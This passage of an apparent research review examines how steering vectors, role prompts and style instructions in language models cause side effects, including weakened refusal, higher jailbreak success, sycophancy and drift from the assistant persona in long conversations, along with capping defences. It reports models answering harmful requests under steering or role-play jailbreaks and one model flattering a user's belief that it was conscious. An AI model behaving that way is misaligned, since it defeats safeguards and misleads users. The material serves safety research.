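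How closely refusal is connected with elaboration varies between models. Ong and colleagues ranked all the behaviors by how strongly they take part in the largest pattern. The tendency to refuse or heavily caveat borderline requests was at the 27th percentile in Gemma-3-4B, the 48th in Gemma-3-12B and the 79th in Qwen. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports an experiment that links the two in the same Qwen model, where a vector for conciseness raised the average success rate of jailbreak attacks.

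The design may understate changes in refusal, because each entry averages over all six prompt sets. A model can volunteer suggestions in almost any conversation, but it has little reason to refuse a tutoring request. If only one set gives it reason to refuse, the average shows a change in refusal at a sixth of its size in that set. This would make refusal look less important in the raw table, though it doesn't explain why refusal ranks so differently in models that answered the same prompts.

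Many side effects have little to do with elaboration, the largest pattern. When the researchers subtracted that pattern from each significant side effect, the remainder was larger than the part they removed in 43 percent of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 50 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 49 percent in Qwen. Between 80 and 85 percent kept the same sign after the subtraction. Yet elaboration accounts for 67 to 71 percent of the total when the effects are squared. Both results can hold because squaring gives large effects more weight, so one change of 1.0 point counts as much as 25 changes of 0.2. The remainders are mostly small, with a median of 0.08 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.13 to 0.14 in the others. For the four main safety behaviors, elaboration accounts for less of the squared total, about 41 to 43 percent in the Gemmas and 60 percent in Qwen.

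The experiment can't show how sycophancy compares with the other behaviors, because nothing on its list of scored behaviors measures flattery or agreement with the user's opinions. The list does include resisting a false premise, correcting misconceptions, and upholding a service policy when a customer pushes for an exception.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, included sycophancy among 53 traits that they steered in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used persona vectors, which are directions computed from responses that show a trait and responses that don't. Sycophancy, exaggeration and hallucination rose most, while traits the models already showed by default barely moved. Nine traits useful to an AI agent, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, gained an average of only 2 to 4 points out of 100. But the default traits already scored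 at least 70, and the test only pushed traits upward, so they had less room to rise. The result also covers only how much each trait changed when it was the one being steered, not how steering it affected other traits.

Ong and colleagues' slopes also don't show which behaviors move first. Initiative and examples would be strong candidates if ratings changed along straight lines, but a statistical test rejected a straight line for 12 to 23 percent of groups of answers, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. The curves were slight, but they could still change the order at low strengths.

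All the vectors were made with the same method, so agreement among them doesn't show that prompts or fine-tuning would move the same behaviors. The experiment also included no base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training created the pattern.

Some of the elaboration pattern could also come from the prompt pairs the researchers used to build the vectors. For many of the behaviors, one prompt asks for extra material and the other asks the model to leave material out. The vectors for unit tests, examples and security checks could therefore all contain a general signal for "add more". Testing this would require vectors built from pairs in which both prompts ask for the same amount of material.

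### Whether the judge created the pattern

Several controls make it unlikely that the main pattern came only from the rating system. To check for near-synonyms in the list, Ong and colleagues counted the patterns in the ratings of 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The ratings had an effective dimension of 29 to 32, and their largest pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 percent of the variation. The comparison is imperfect because ratings of single answers contain more random noise than slopes averaged over many answers, and noise raises the effective dimension. Still, noise alone can't easily explain the gap between about 30 for the ratings and about 5 for the slopes.

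Behaviors with opposite definitions don't explain the result either. Some pairs of behaviors almost never score high in the same answer, so a rise in one nearly guarantees a fall in the other. These pairs make up 12 to 17 percent of the significant side effects and about the same share of all pairs. If they had created the pattern, their share of the significant side effects should be larger than their share of all pairs.

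Length is a more serious concern, because the vectors that take part most strongly in the main pattern also lengthen answers most. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.93 or 0.94 in every model, where 1 would mean the same order. To test whether the judge was favoring long answers, the researchers used unsteered answers to estimate how each rating changes with length, subtracted that effect from the steered ratings and rebuilt the tables. The main pattern's share rose from between 56 and 65 percent to between 71 and 76 percent. A simpler model, in which every side effect passes through length, explained only 11 to 19 percent of the variance. The vectors seem to change what the model includes, and the extra material makes the answers longer.

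The rank correlation between Gemma-4-31B and the second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, was 0.93 on nearly 35,000 ratings. But all three final tables rely on Gemma-4-31B alone, and the check against human ratings gives it only weak support. A language model drafted the human ratings, and one of the researchers corrected them without seeing Gemma's scores. They covered only 20 test answers for each of 15 behaviors, and their rank correlation with Gemma's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 across behaviors. Four behaviors reached the preset standard of 0.70, namely detecting harmful intent, showing empathy, writing simply for beginners and using analogies. Initiative and example-giving, the two behaviors with the largest side effects, are not among them.

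The measurements are repeatable, at least with the same judge. When Ong and colleagues divided the data in half, the 100 largest side effects in each half had the same sign in the other half at least 99 percent of the time. In the smaller Gemma, differences between prompt sets were much less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.28 between the halves. The experiment is therefore better evidence about average side effects than about how a vector's effects differ between, say, coding and customer support. In a small control, a random vector hardly changed the ratings.

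### Side effects that don't run both ways

Two behaviors can affect each other in opposite ways. In a hypothetical case, steering toward humor could make answers more empathetic, while steering toward empathy makes them less humorous. Ong and colleagues found opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, which came to 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. When they repeatedly split the prompts at random, 95 to 100 percent of these pairs kept both signs in each half.

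A single shared pattern could not produce these pairs. Suppose vector i pushes the pattern with strength sᵢ, and behavior j responds to it with sensitivity tⱼ. The effect of i on j is then sᵢtⱼ, and the effect of j on i is sⱼtᵢ. Multiplying them gives:

(sᵢtⱼ)(sⱼtᵢ) = (sᵢtᵢ)(sⱼtⱼ)

The right-hand side is the product of the two intended effects. Both are positive for working vectors, so the two side effects must have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, there must be at least one more pattern, and elaboration can't be the whole explanation.

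Cosine similarity, the usual way of guessing whether two vectors will interfere, can't predict that the effect between humor and empathy will be positive in one direction and negative in the other, because the cosine is the same in either order.

Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly even apart from these pairs. Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviors they had left out of the fit. The plain cosine explained 6 percent of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 percent in Qwen. Correcting for the broad direction that all the vectors share raised the Gemma figures to between 21 and 23 percent. When the researchers removed the single component that the vectors share most, the best figure for each model fell to 3 percent or less. The predictive power of cosine similarity thus seems to depend mostly on that component.

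Closeness to the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusal either. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and the statistical uncertainty allowed for a weak positive correlation of 0.19 at most. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) attributes large changes in jailbreak success to overlap with refusal. Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

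Other experiments also show that the angle between vectors is a poor guide. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) placed vectors at right angles before combining them, but some interference remained. Sycophancy and warmth were hard to separate because few examples were warm without being sycophantic. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering toward nervousness changed nervousness much more than carelessness.

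*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason. Adding a random vector at right angles to each of the vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effects, with average differences of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. If the two vectors have the same length, their sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original. Vectors can therefore point in noticeably different directions and have almost the same effect.

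*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* gives a more extreme example from a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked through 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, use files or ask the user for help. The five steering vectors, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk-taking and deference, were almost at right angles to each other, with no cosine above 0.09. Yet all five, including the one for deference, made the model ask for help less often.

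The main pattern here is whether the model acts or asks for help, so the leading pattern may depend on the tasks and on what the researchers score. The evidence for a shared tendency to act is weaker than it looks, partly because the autonomy score counts every run without a request for help as autonomous, even if the model does nothing useful. The vectors for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on that score, at 1.29 standard deviations each, but they mostly stopped the requests without replacing them with other actions. The other three vectors provide better evidence because they also increased the model's use of its other tools. Most of the vectors also came from different layers, which makes the cosines between them hard to interpret.

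### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method follows the vector to a later layer. First, they train a linear formula rⱼ to predict the judge's rating of behavior j from the residual stream at that layer. They then fit a map W that estimates the later residual stream from the residual stream at the steering layer. Both need only ordinary, unsteered answers. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behavior j is:

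M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, with vᵢ = (1, 0) and rⱼ = (0, 1). These vectors are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), the forecast is 0.8.

The forecasts were more accurate than cosine similarity but far from exact. For vectors left out of the fit, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. For the 10 percent of side effects with the largest predictions, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

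Most of the error came from the formulas used to recognize behaviors. When the researchers refitted those formulas to measured side effects and used the actual change in the residual stream, the correlation for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. So a linear formula can account for a good part of a vector's side effects, but one learned from ordinary text often uses the wrong direction.

Knowing which behaviors are sensitive worked better than the forecast for finding the largest side effects. For each new vector, the researchers flagged the five behaviors that other vectors had moved most on average. Between 42 and 54 percent of the flagged effects were among the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the forecasting method. The forecast was more useful for predicting whether a behavior would rise or fall.

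## Other steering experiments and the effect on refusal

In the 67-behavior experiment, refusal was closely tied to the main pattern in one model and only weakly in another. Safety researchers have tested whether steering a model toward something other than refusal changes how often it refuses. For plainly harmful requests, it does, but the average change is only a few percentage points. Large changes appear mostly when a jailbreak has already weakened refusal.

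### Safety audits of steering vectors

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026, researchers steered six chat models toward or away from traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then counted how many of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, received an unsafe answer. Steering raised this share by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50.

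The averages are much smaller. The researchers tested each request on its own and inside two simple jailbreak templates, then averaged the size of the change over all vectors and strengths. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
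| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

Results for plain requests and jailbreaks may differ partly because their starting rates leave different amounts of room for change. A jailbreak's success rate can fall by 50 points only if it was at least 50% before steering. A jailbreak may also bring many requests close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering, so that even a small effect from steering can change whether the model refuses.

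Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A self-awareness vector reduced these refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased them. The vectors therefore seem to affect the models' general willingness to answer.

The researchers attribute these effects to overlap with the refusal direction. They compared each vector's cosine similarity to that direction with its effect on jailbreak success. The similarity explained 85 to 91 percent of the variance in five models but only 2 percent in Qwen2.5-3B. This analysis used the template with the clearest effect, and the p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors per model.

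Overlap with the refusal direction seems to have a smaller role when tested directly. When the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along that direction, the average change shrank by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers two explanations for why most of the change remained. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part. Similarity to the refusal direction may also merely accompany whatever causes the effect.

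*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B made jailbreaks more successful for every steered behavior and every type of jailbreak tested. It also concludes that the part of a vector that weakens safety can be separated from the part that produces the intended behavior, though removing any single known direction doesn't do this reliably. If so, steering a model to be more concise, for example, doesn't have to weaken its refusals.

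These audits measure little besides refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, covered more behaviors. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They used five steering methods and scored the results on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, covers every dataset outside the area they meant to change:

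entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The entanglement measure gives extra weight to large side effects. Four changes of 0, 0, 0 and 20 points give an entanglement of 10, while four changes of 5 points give 5.

Whichever area the researchers steered, the largest side effects were in moral and political judgment and in social behaviors such as sycophancy, favoring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to keep the user talking. The most affected area had an entanglement above 10 percent in Llama and around 5 percent in the other two models, while reasoning stayed below 2 percent. Compliance with harmful requests was not among the two most affected areas, even when the researchers steered hallucination or bias. This counts against the idea that refusal always moves most, although refusal may have had little room to rise because it was already near its ceiling.

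Some individual side effects were much larger. The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety* reports declines of up to 76 percent in social behaviors. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 21 percent to the right in one case and 19 percent to the left in another. It also made Llama answer some harmful requests, even with a method designed to limit side effects.

The steering method itself may cause some of the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to bring a given concept into the model's answers, and each method was tested on up to 500 concepts. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of side effect, including changes in fluency, knowledge, math, bias, jailbreak success and false refusals.

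One of the strongest steering methods raised the concept score in Gemma-2-9B by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The 11 other measures worsened by an average of 12 percent of their range. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects. The common difference-of-means method did poorly in the smaller model:

| Change in Gemma-2-2B, on scales from 0 to 2 | Written prompt | Difference of means |
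|---|---|---|
| Expression of the concept | +0.96 | +0.31 |
| Relevance to the user's request | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Fluency | −0.01 | −0.26 |

Many cross-effect experiments use difference-of-means vectors, which are a crude way to steer a model. Some of the side effects may therefore come from the method rather than from the assistant being easy to disturb in a few particular ways.

Yang and colleagues found that, in Gemma-2-9B, the methods that did the most damage on one measure generally did the most damage on the others. False refusals were an exception, as the methods' ranking on them correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings. This suggests that changes in false refusal are not just a symptom of general damage, although a negative correlation could also arise because a badly damaged model writes nonsense instead of refusing.

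### Closeness to the decision to refuse

Overlap between two behaviors doesn't necessarily mean that changing one will change the other. Sharma and colleagues, a group at Oxford, propose that a second condition matters, which is how close the altered behavior lies to the model's choice between refusing and complying. They tested this mainly on five kinds of request that models refuse: harmful, sexual, deceptive, in breach of copyright, or against a platform's policy. The method has six steps:

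1. The researchers give the model each request with two different instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. They subtract the two residual streams at the last token.
2. They present the request again with a neutral instruction to apply safety policies and write REFUSE or COMPLY. The decision margin is log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY). If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is about 2.2.
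3. Among the main patterns in the differences from step 1, they find the two that correlate most strongly with the margin. These define the decision subspace.
4. They remove the decision subspace from the differences. For each kind of refusal, the two largest remaining patterns define a plane.
5. They measure the overlap between two planes by averaging the squared cosines of the two angles between them. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give an overlap of (0.81 + 0.09) / 2, or 0.45. Identical planes score 1 and planes at right angles score 0.
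6. They remove one kind's plane from the residual stream and record how the decision margin changes for every kind. For this step they use planes computed before removing the decision subspace.

A simplified case shows why closeness to the decision could produce wide effects. Suppose the model's choice depends only on the position of the residual stream h along one direction d, and the researchers remove another direction b. Both directions have length one. The position along d then changes by:

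−(b·h)(b·d)

The first factor is how far a request lies along b, so it is large for every kind of request that shares b. The second factor is the cosine between b and the decision direction. If h extends 5 units along b, the decision shifts by 4 units when the cosine is 0.8 but by only 0.5 units when it is 0.1. A side effect is therefore large only when the requests share b and b is closely aligned with the decision direction.

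This also explains how an effect can be mainly one-way. If the direction for deceptive requests lies close to the decision to refuse and the direction for sexual requests does not, removing the deception direction can change both kinds of refusal, while removing the sexual-content direction changes little. Sharma and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Gemma-2-9B.

In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, side effects were nearly as large as intended effects. Removing a plane changed the margin for its own kind of refusal by 3.1 to 5.0 on average, depending on the model, and the margins for other kinds by 3.0 to 4.7. Overlap alone predicted the size of these side effects poorly, with correlations of 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral. Strong effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and the plane lay close to the decision subspace.

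The design makes such a result more likely, because the planes removed in step 6 still contain the decision signal, and removing that signal should affect every kind of refusal. The five kinds also share the same pair of instructions, which may add a common component to all the planes. The results from larger models are less consistent. In one analysis, planes farther from the decision had larger side effects, especially in Llama-3.3-70B, which is the opposite of the main result.

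The experiment is better evidence that different kinds of refusal are connected than that other behaviors affect refusal. Still, it suggests testing whether a humor or formality vector has a large component along the decision to comply or refuse. If it does, the vector could change many kinds of refusal even though it has nothing to do with safety.

### Sycophancy and refusal

Steering experiments partly support the idea that a model eager to please is also more willing to help with harmful requests. In the ACL audit, vectors for sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful and pointed away from the refusal direction. Conversely, Siu and colleagues found that steering models to answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic and more inclined to keep the user talking.

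Training experiments give different results. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models on a mixture of 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. In a second version, it added a sycophancy feature to the residual stream during training and removed it afterwards. The feature supplies some of the sycophancy in the training answers, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it.

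The method greatly reduced the sycophancy that the models acquired, but refusal of 296 harmful requests did not rise by a similar amount. Compared with ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning, sycophancy fell by 43.0 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model, but refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. In the 9-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. In the 35-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 53.5 points and refusal rose by only 1.7. Refusal in that model was roughly 80 percent, so the gain wasn't small because refusal was already near its maximum. Random features could produce gains in refusal just as large.

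Reversing the sign of the added feature made the models more sycophantic and again changed refusal little. Sycophancy and refusal of plain harmful requests can therefore change separately.

Sycophancy and refusal were more closely linked when the user pressured the model to comply. On the same 296 requests with such pressure, ordinary sycophantic fine-tuning lowered refusal by 7.8 points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest. Selected models trained with the added feature refused more often than the ordinary fine-tuned ones, by 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points, which reversed about 95 percent of the drop in the largest model. But the researchers revised some of the training recipes during the work and describe those results as exploratory, so the size of the recovery needs confirmation.

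Giving in to the user may thus be part of refusal under pressure but not of refusal in general. The size of the losses also shows that the two larger base models already refused at least a quarter of the pressured requests, so these refusals can't come entirely from fine-tuning.

Steering with vectors built for other purposes changes sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, taken from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. In each test question, a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The researchers measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other.

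On average, the three role vectors reduced this measure 68 percent as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98 percent as much in Qwen 3 32B. But the cosine similarity between each role vector and the sycophancy vector was below 0.17 in absolute value.

The drop in sycophancy was partly to be expected, because a skeptic or a devil's advocate is supposed to disagree. The researchers also used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength. If sycophancy lay on a simple agreement axis, roles such as peacekeeper and collaborator should have increased it, but they did not reliably do so. Qwen already chose the agreeing answer 84 percent of the time, which left little room for an increase.

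### Random directions

The results for random vectors conflict. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to models that had answered none of the harmful test requests before steering. The chance of a harmful answer rose to 2–27 percent in the September 2025 preprint and 1–13 percent in the ICLR 2026 conference version. In contrast, Ong and colleagues found that random vectors changed ratings by about 0.007 on their four-point scale.

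| Study | Random change | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Add a vector | Harmful requests answered | From 0% to 1–13% in the conference version |
| Ong and colleagues | Add a vector at low strength | Behavior ratings from 1 to 4 | About 0.007 |
| Kelkar and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | Add a vector | Log preference for agreeing | −0.15 |
| Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen 3 32B | Add a vector | Log preference for agreeing | −0.76 |
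| Sharma and colleagues | Remove a plane | Log preference for refusing | Changes of 0.013–0.025 |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because their outcome measures differ so much in sensitivity. Suppose a random vector made a model comply with 13 percent of the prompts in Ong and colleagues' borderline set, and lowered the refusal rating for each of those prompts by the full 3 points. The average rating would fall by 0.39 for that set, but by only 0.065 across all six prompt sets. The smallest side effect their design can detect is 0.10 to 0.12, so it could miss even an effect at the top of the range in the conference version. Their random control is also very small, with six cells of data and one random seed.

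The prompts also differ. Korznikov and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, so a single full answer is a clear failure. Ong and colleagues' borderline set includes requests that are harmless or have legitimate uses, so a helpful answer is not necessarily a failure.

The strength of the added vector may matter as much as either factor. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues capped the added vector at 6 percent of the residual stream's typical length. Results from a random vector of that size are little evidence about stronger ones, and neither result can establish how refusal changes across the whole range of strengths. A fair comparison would apply the same random vectors to the same model at several matched strengths and measure both harmful answers and behavior ratings.

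Models also differ in how sensitive they are to random vectors. In Kelkar and colleagues' experiment, these vectors barely affected Gemma but cut the odds of the agreeing answer roughly in half in Qwen. The role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average in Gemma, but only 1.0 to 1.7 in Qwen. Part of the apparent control over sycophancy in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction. With only two possible answers, a disturbance that makes the choice more random will pull Qwen's initial 84 percent agreement rate toward 50 percent. The same process would have less effect on Gemma, which started at 59.7 percent.

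Sharma and colleagues' random control has tiny effects because it removes very little of the residual stream. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random plane typically contains about 2/4096, or 0.05 percent, of the squared length. Adding a random vector can change the stream by any amount, so the tiny effects of removal don't contradict Korznikov and colleagues.

Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 11.5 percent of harmful requests when steered with the JSON vector. Random vectors had effects of that size in other models, so the increase need not be specific to JSON. Xiong and colleagues also found that the JSON vector reduced refusal less than their compliance vector did on a second set of harmful requests. The vector's direction therefore seems to affect how much refusal falls, even if a random disturbance can cause some of the drop.

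Random vectors lie almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so any effect they have on refusal is hard to explain as a push along that direction. If they regularly make models answer harmful requests, either later layers must turn an unrelated disturbance into a change in refusal, or the disturbance must disrupt some other step that refusal needs. These models also gave no harmful answers before steering, so the rate of harmful answers could only rise.

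## Prompts, role-play and long conversations

Most people who change a chat model's behavior do so with words, without altering its weights or directly editing its internal activity. Role prompts and some conversations move a model away from its default assistant character, while short style instructions mostly change how much it elaborates. Wording also affects sycophancy, but the tendency to follow a user's suggestion and the tendency to give in to an objection seem to come from different stages of training.

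### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate, and looked for the main internal differences between the roles. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has four steps:

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers write five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each role gets all the combinations, which makes 1,200 answers.
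2. A judge model labels each answer as fully in the role, partly in it (the model still identifies as an AI) or not in it.
3. The researchers average the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of a role's answers. Full and partial role-play give separate vectors if there are at least ten answers of that kind. This yields 377 to 463 role vectors per model.
4. They subtract the average of all the role vectors and split the rest into principal components, which are patterns like those from a singular value decomposition.

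Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components account for 70 percent of the variation among the role vectors. For the same number of random vectors, reaching 70 percent would take more than 200 components.

The first component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. It is nearly the same in all three models. The researchers scored every role by how closely it aligned with this component, and the scores from any two models correlated above 0.92. The smaller components are less similar across models. Qwen and Llama have similar second components (0.89), but Gemma's is different, and Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with theirs.

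The models' default answers lie at the consultant end. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant is 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 for the next nine. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

axis = mean(default answers) − mean(fully role-played answers)

Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer in every model. The base version of Gemma 2 27B has nearly the same components, so post-training may not have created them.

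The choice of roles helps produce this result. The researchers wanted varied characters, and a list that includes both leviathans and consultants will show a large contrast between them. A list of 275 office jobs might have a different first component. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, one end of the first component again resembled the assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) and the other did not (flippant, mercurial, bitter). But that list also consists of differences in character.

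In 18,777 answers based on a collection of real conversations, the role components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in the residual stream. Much of the rest probably reflects topic and wording, so these figures don't measure how much of a model's behavior depends on the axis. But they do show that a few patterns can summarize the differences between roles without covering everything that changes from one answer to the next.

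### Steering and capping along the axis

The researchers steered the models along the axis to test whether it controls behavior. They gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "What is your name?". Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still described themselves as AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to become the character. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on nonhuman characters more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

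A model's position on the axis also affects how often it gives harmful answers. Role-play jailbreaks, combined with harmful requests in 1,100 prompts, produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time. Without the jailbreak, the rate was 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but redirected its answer to something harmless. Counting only refusals would have missed most of this effect. Steering away from the assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, although their success rates could only have risen by 12 to 35 percentage points.

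Activation capping is a more selective intervention. It changes the residual stream only when its position on the axis falls below a set limit:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the residual stream's position along it, and τ is the lower limit on that position. If τ is 5, a position of 2 rises to 5, and a position of 7 stays the same.

The researchers set the limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 recorded answers and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be on new ones. The tests also don't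 measure flattery, hedging or elaboration, which capping might change.

### Drift in long conversations

Some conversations move a model along the axis even though nobody asks it to play a role. For each of four subjects, the researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. All three models tested stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved much farther away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and this happened with each of the three models that played the user.

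The model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the next answer's position, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far that answer moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away. In one jailbroken conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back far enough that it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

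A model that leaves the assistant character doesn't necessarily give harmful answers. The researchers started conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then followed each one with 440 harmful requests. Distance from the assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained 15 to 27 percent of the variance. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

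A few case studies suggest that a model's position on the axis is linked to sycophancy and hedging. In one, a user insisted that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but as its position on the axis fell, it began to confirm the user's theories, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, it kept hedging. This is consistent with the axis controlling both behaviors, but the researchers picked the conversation because it went wrong, and they did not score hedging and sycophancy systematically.

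In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied drift in real coding sessions. They copied a session of 9,643 steps at 12 points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they asked the same question after filler text of the same length and structure. A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how much each answer sounded like the default assistant. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the coding session than after the filler.

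The change often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the change doesn't depend on one session's particular history. After the filler, a model might say it had no preferences, while after the coding session it might choose Python. Ding and colleagues also counted features of the text without a judge. The pattern that explained the most variation (35 percent) agreed with the judge's ratings. In ordinary chat without tools, coding sessions could also lead models to write more than the single command requested.

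Hedging and elaboration both change here, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hedging measure counts phrases such as "as an AI" and "I don't have", which disclaim personal preferences. A model could drop these phrases and still express doubt about facts as often as before.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant end. The timing of the measurements may explain the difference. *The Assistant Axis* measured the residual stream while models answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterward. Those questions may themselves move a model away from the assistant, but they can't explain the whole gap, because the models also answered them after the filler text.

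### Style instructions

Style instructions are a much smaller change than a new role. Cho and colleagues surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and identified 12 styles that developers often request. They added these one at a time to the system prompts of GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. A judge model compared each styled answer with a neutral one and picked which showed more of each of the 12 styles. This gave a 12 by 12 table of win rates, where 50 percent means no effect.

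Averaged over the three models, answers from a model told to be concise beat neutral answers on expertise only 25.6 percent of the time and on helpfulness 23.2 percent of the time. Length accounts for much of the pattern. Answers were longer than the neutral ones in only about a fifth of comparisons when the model was told to be concise or efficient, but in nearly three quarters when it was told to be outgoing or engaging. Longer answers also tended to win on friendliness and empathy.

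This resembles the contrast between elaborate and terse answers in the 67-behavior steering experiment. Some of it may come from the judge, Qwen3-8B, which could be scoring longer answers higher on expertise and warmth. The 12 styles don't include refusal, sycophancy or hedging, so the experiment can't show whether elaboration changes more than those behaviors do.

Two instructions can have opposite side effects on each other's intended trait. An instruction to be expert made answers seem more efficient (a 66.0 percent win rate), but an instruction to be efficient made them seem less expert (a win rate below 40 percent). As with steering vectors, a single shared pattern can't produce this result when both instructions also have their intended effects.

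Cho and colleagues then chose five strong side effects and tried to remove each one by asking for both styles at once. The table gives win rates against neutral answers:

| Style requested, and style lost | Requested style: alone → both | Lost style: alone → both |
|---|---|---|
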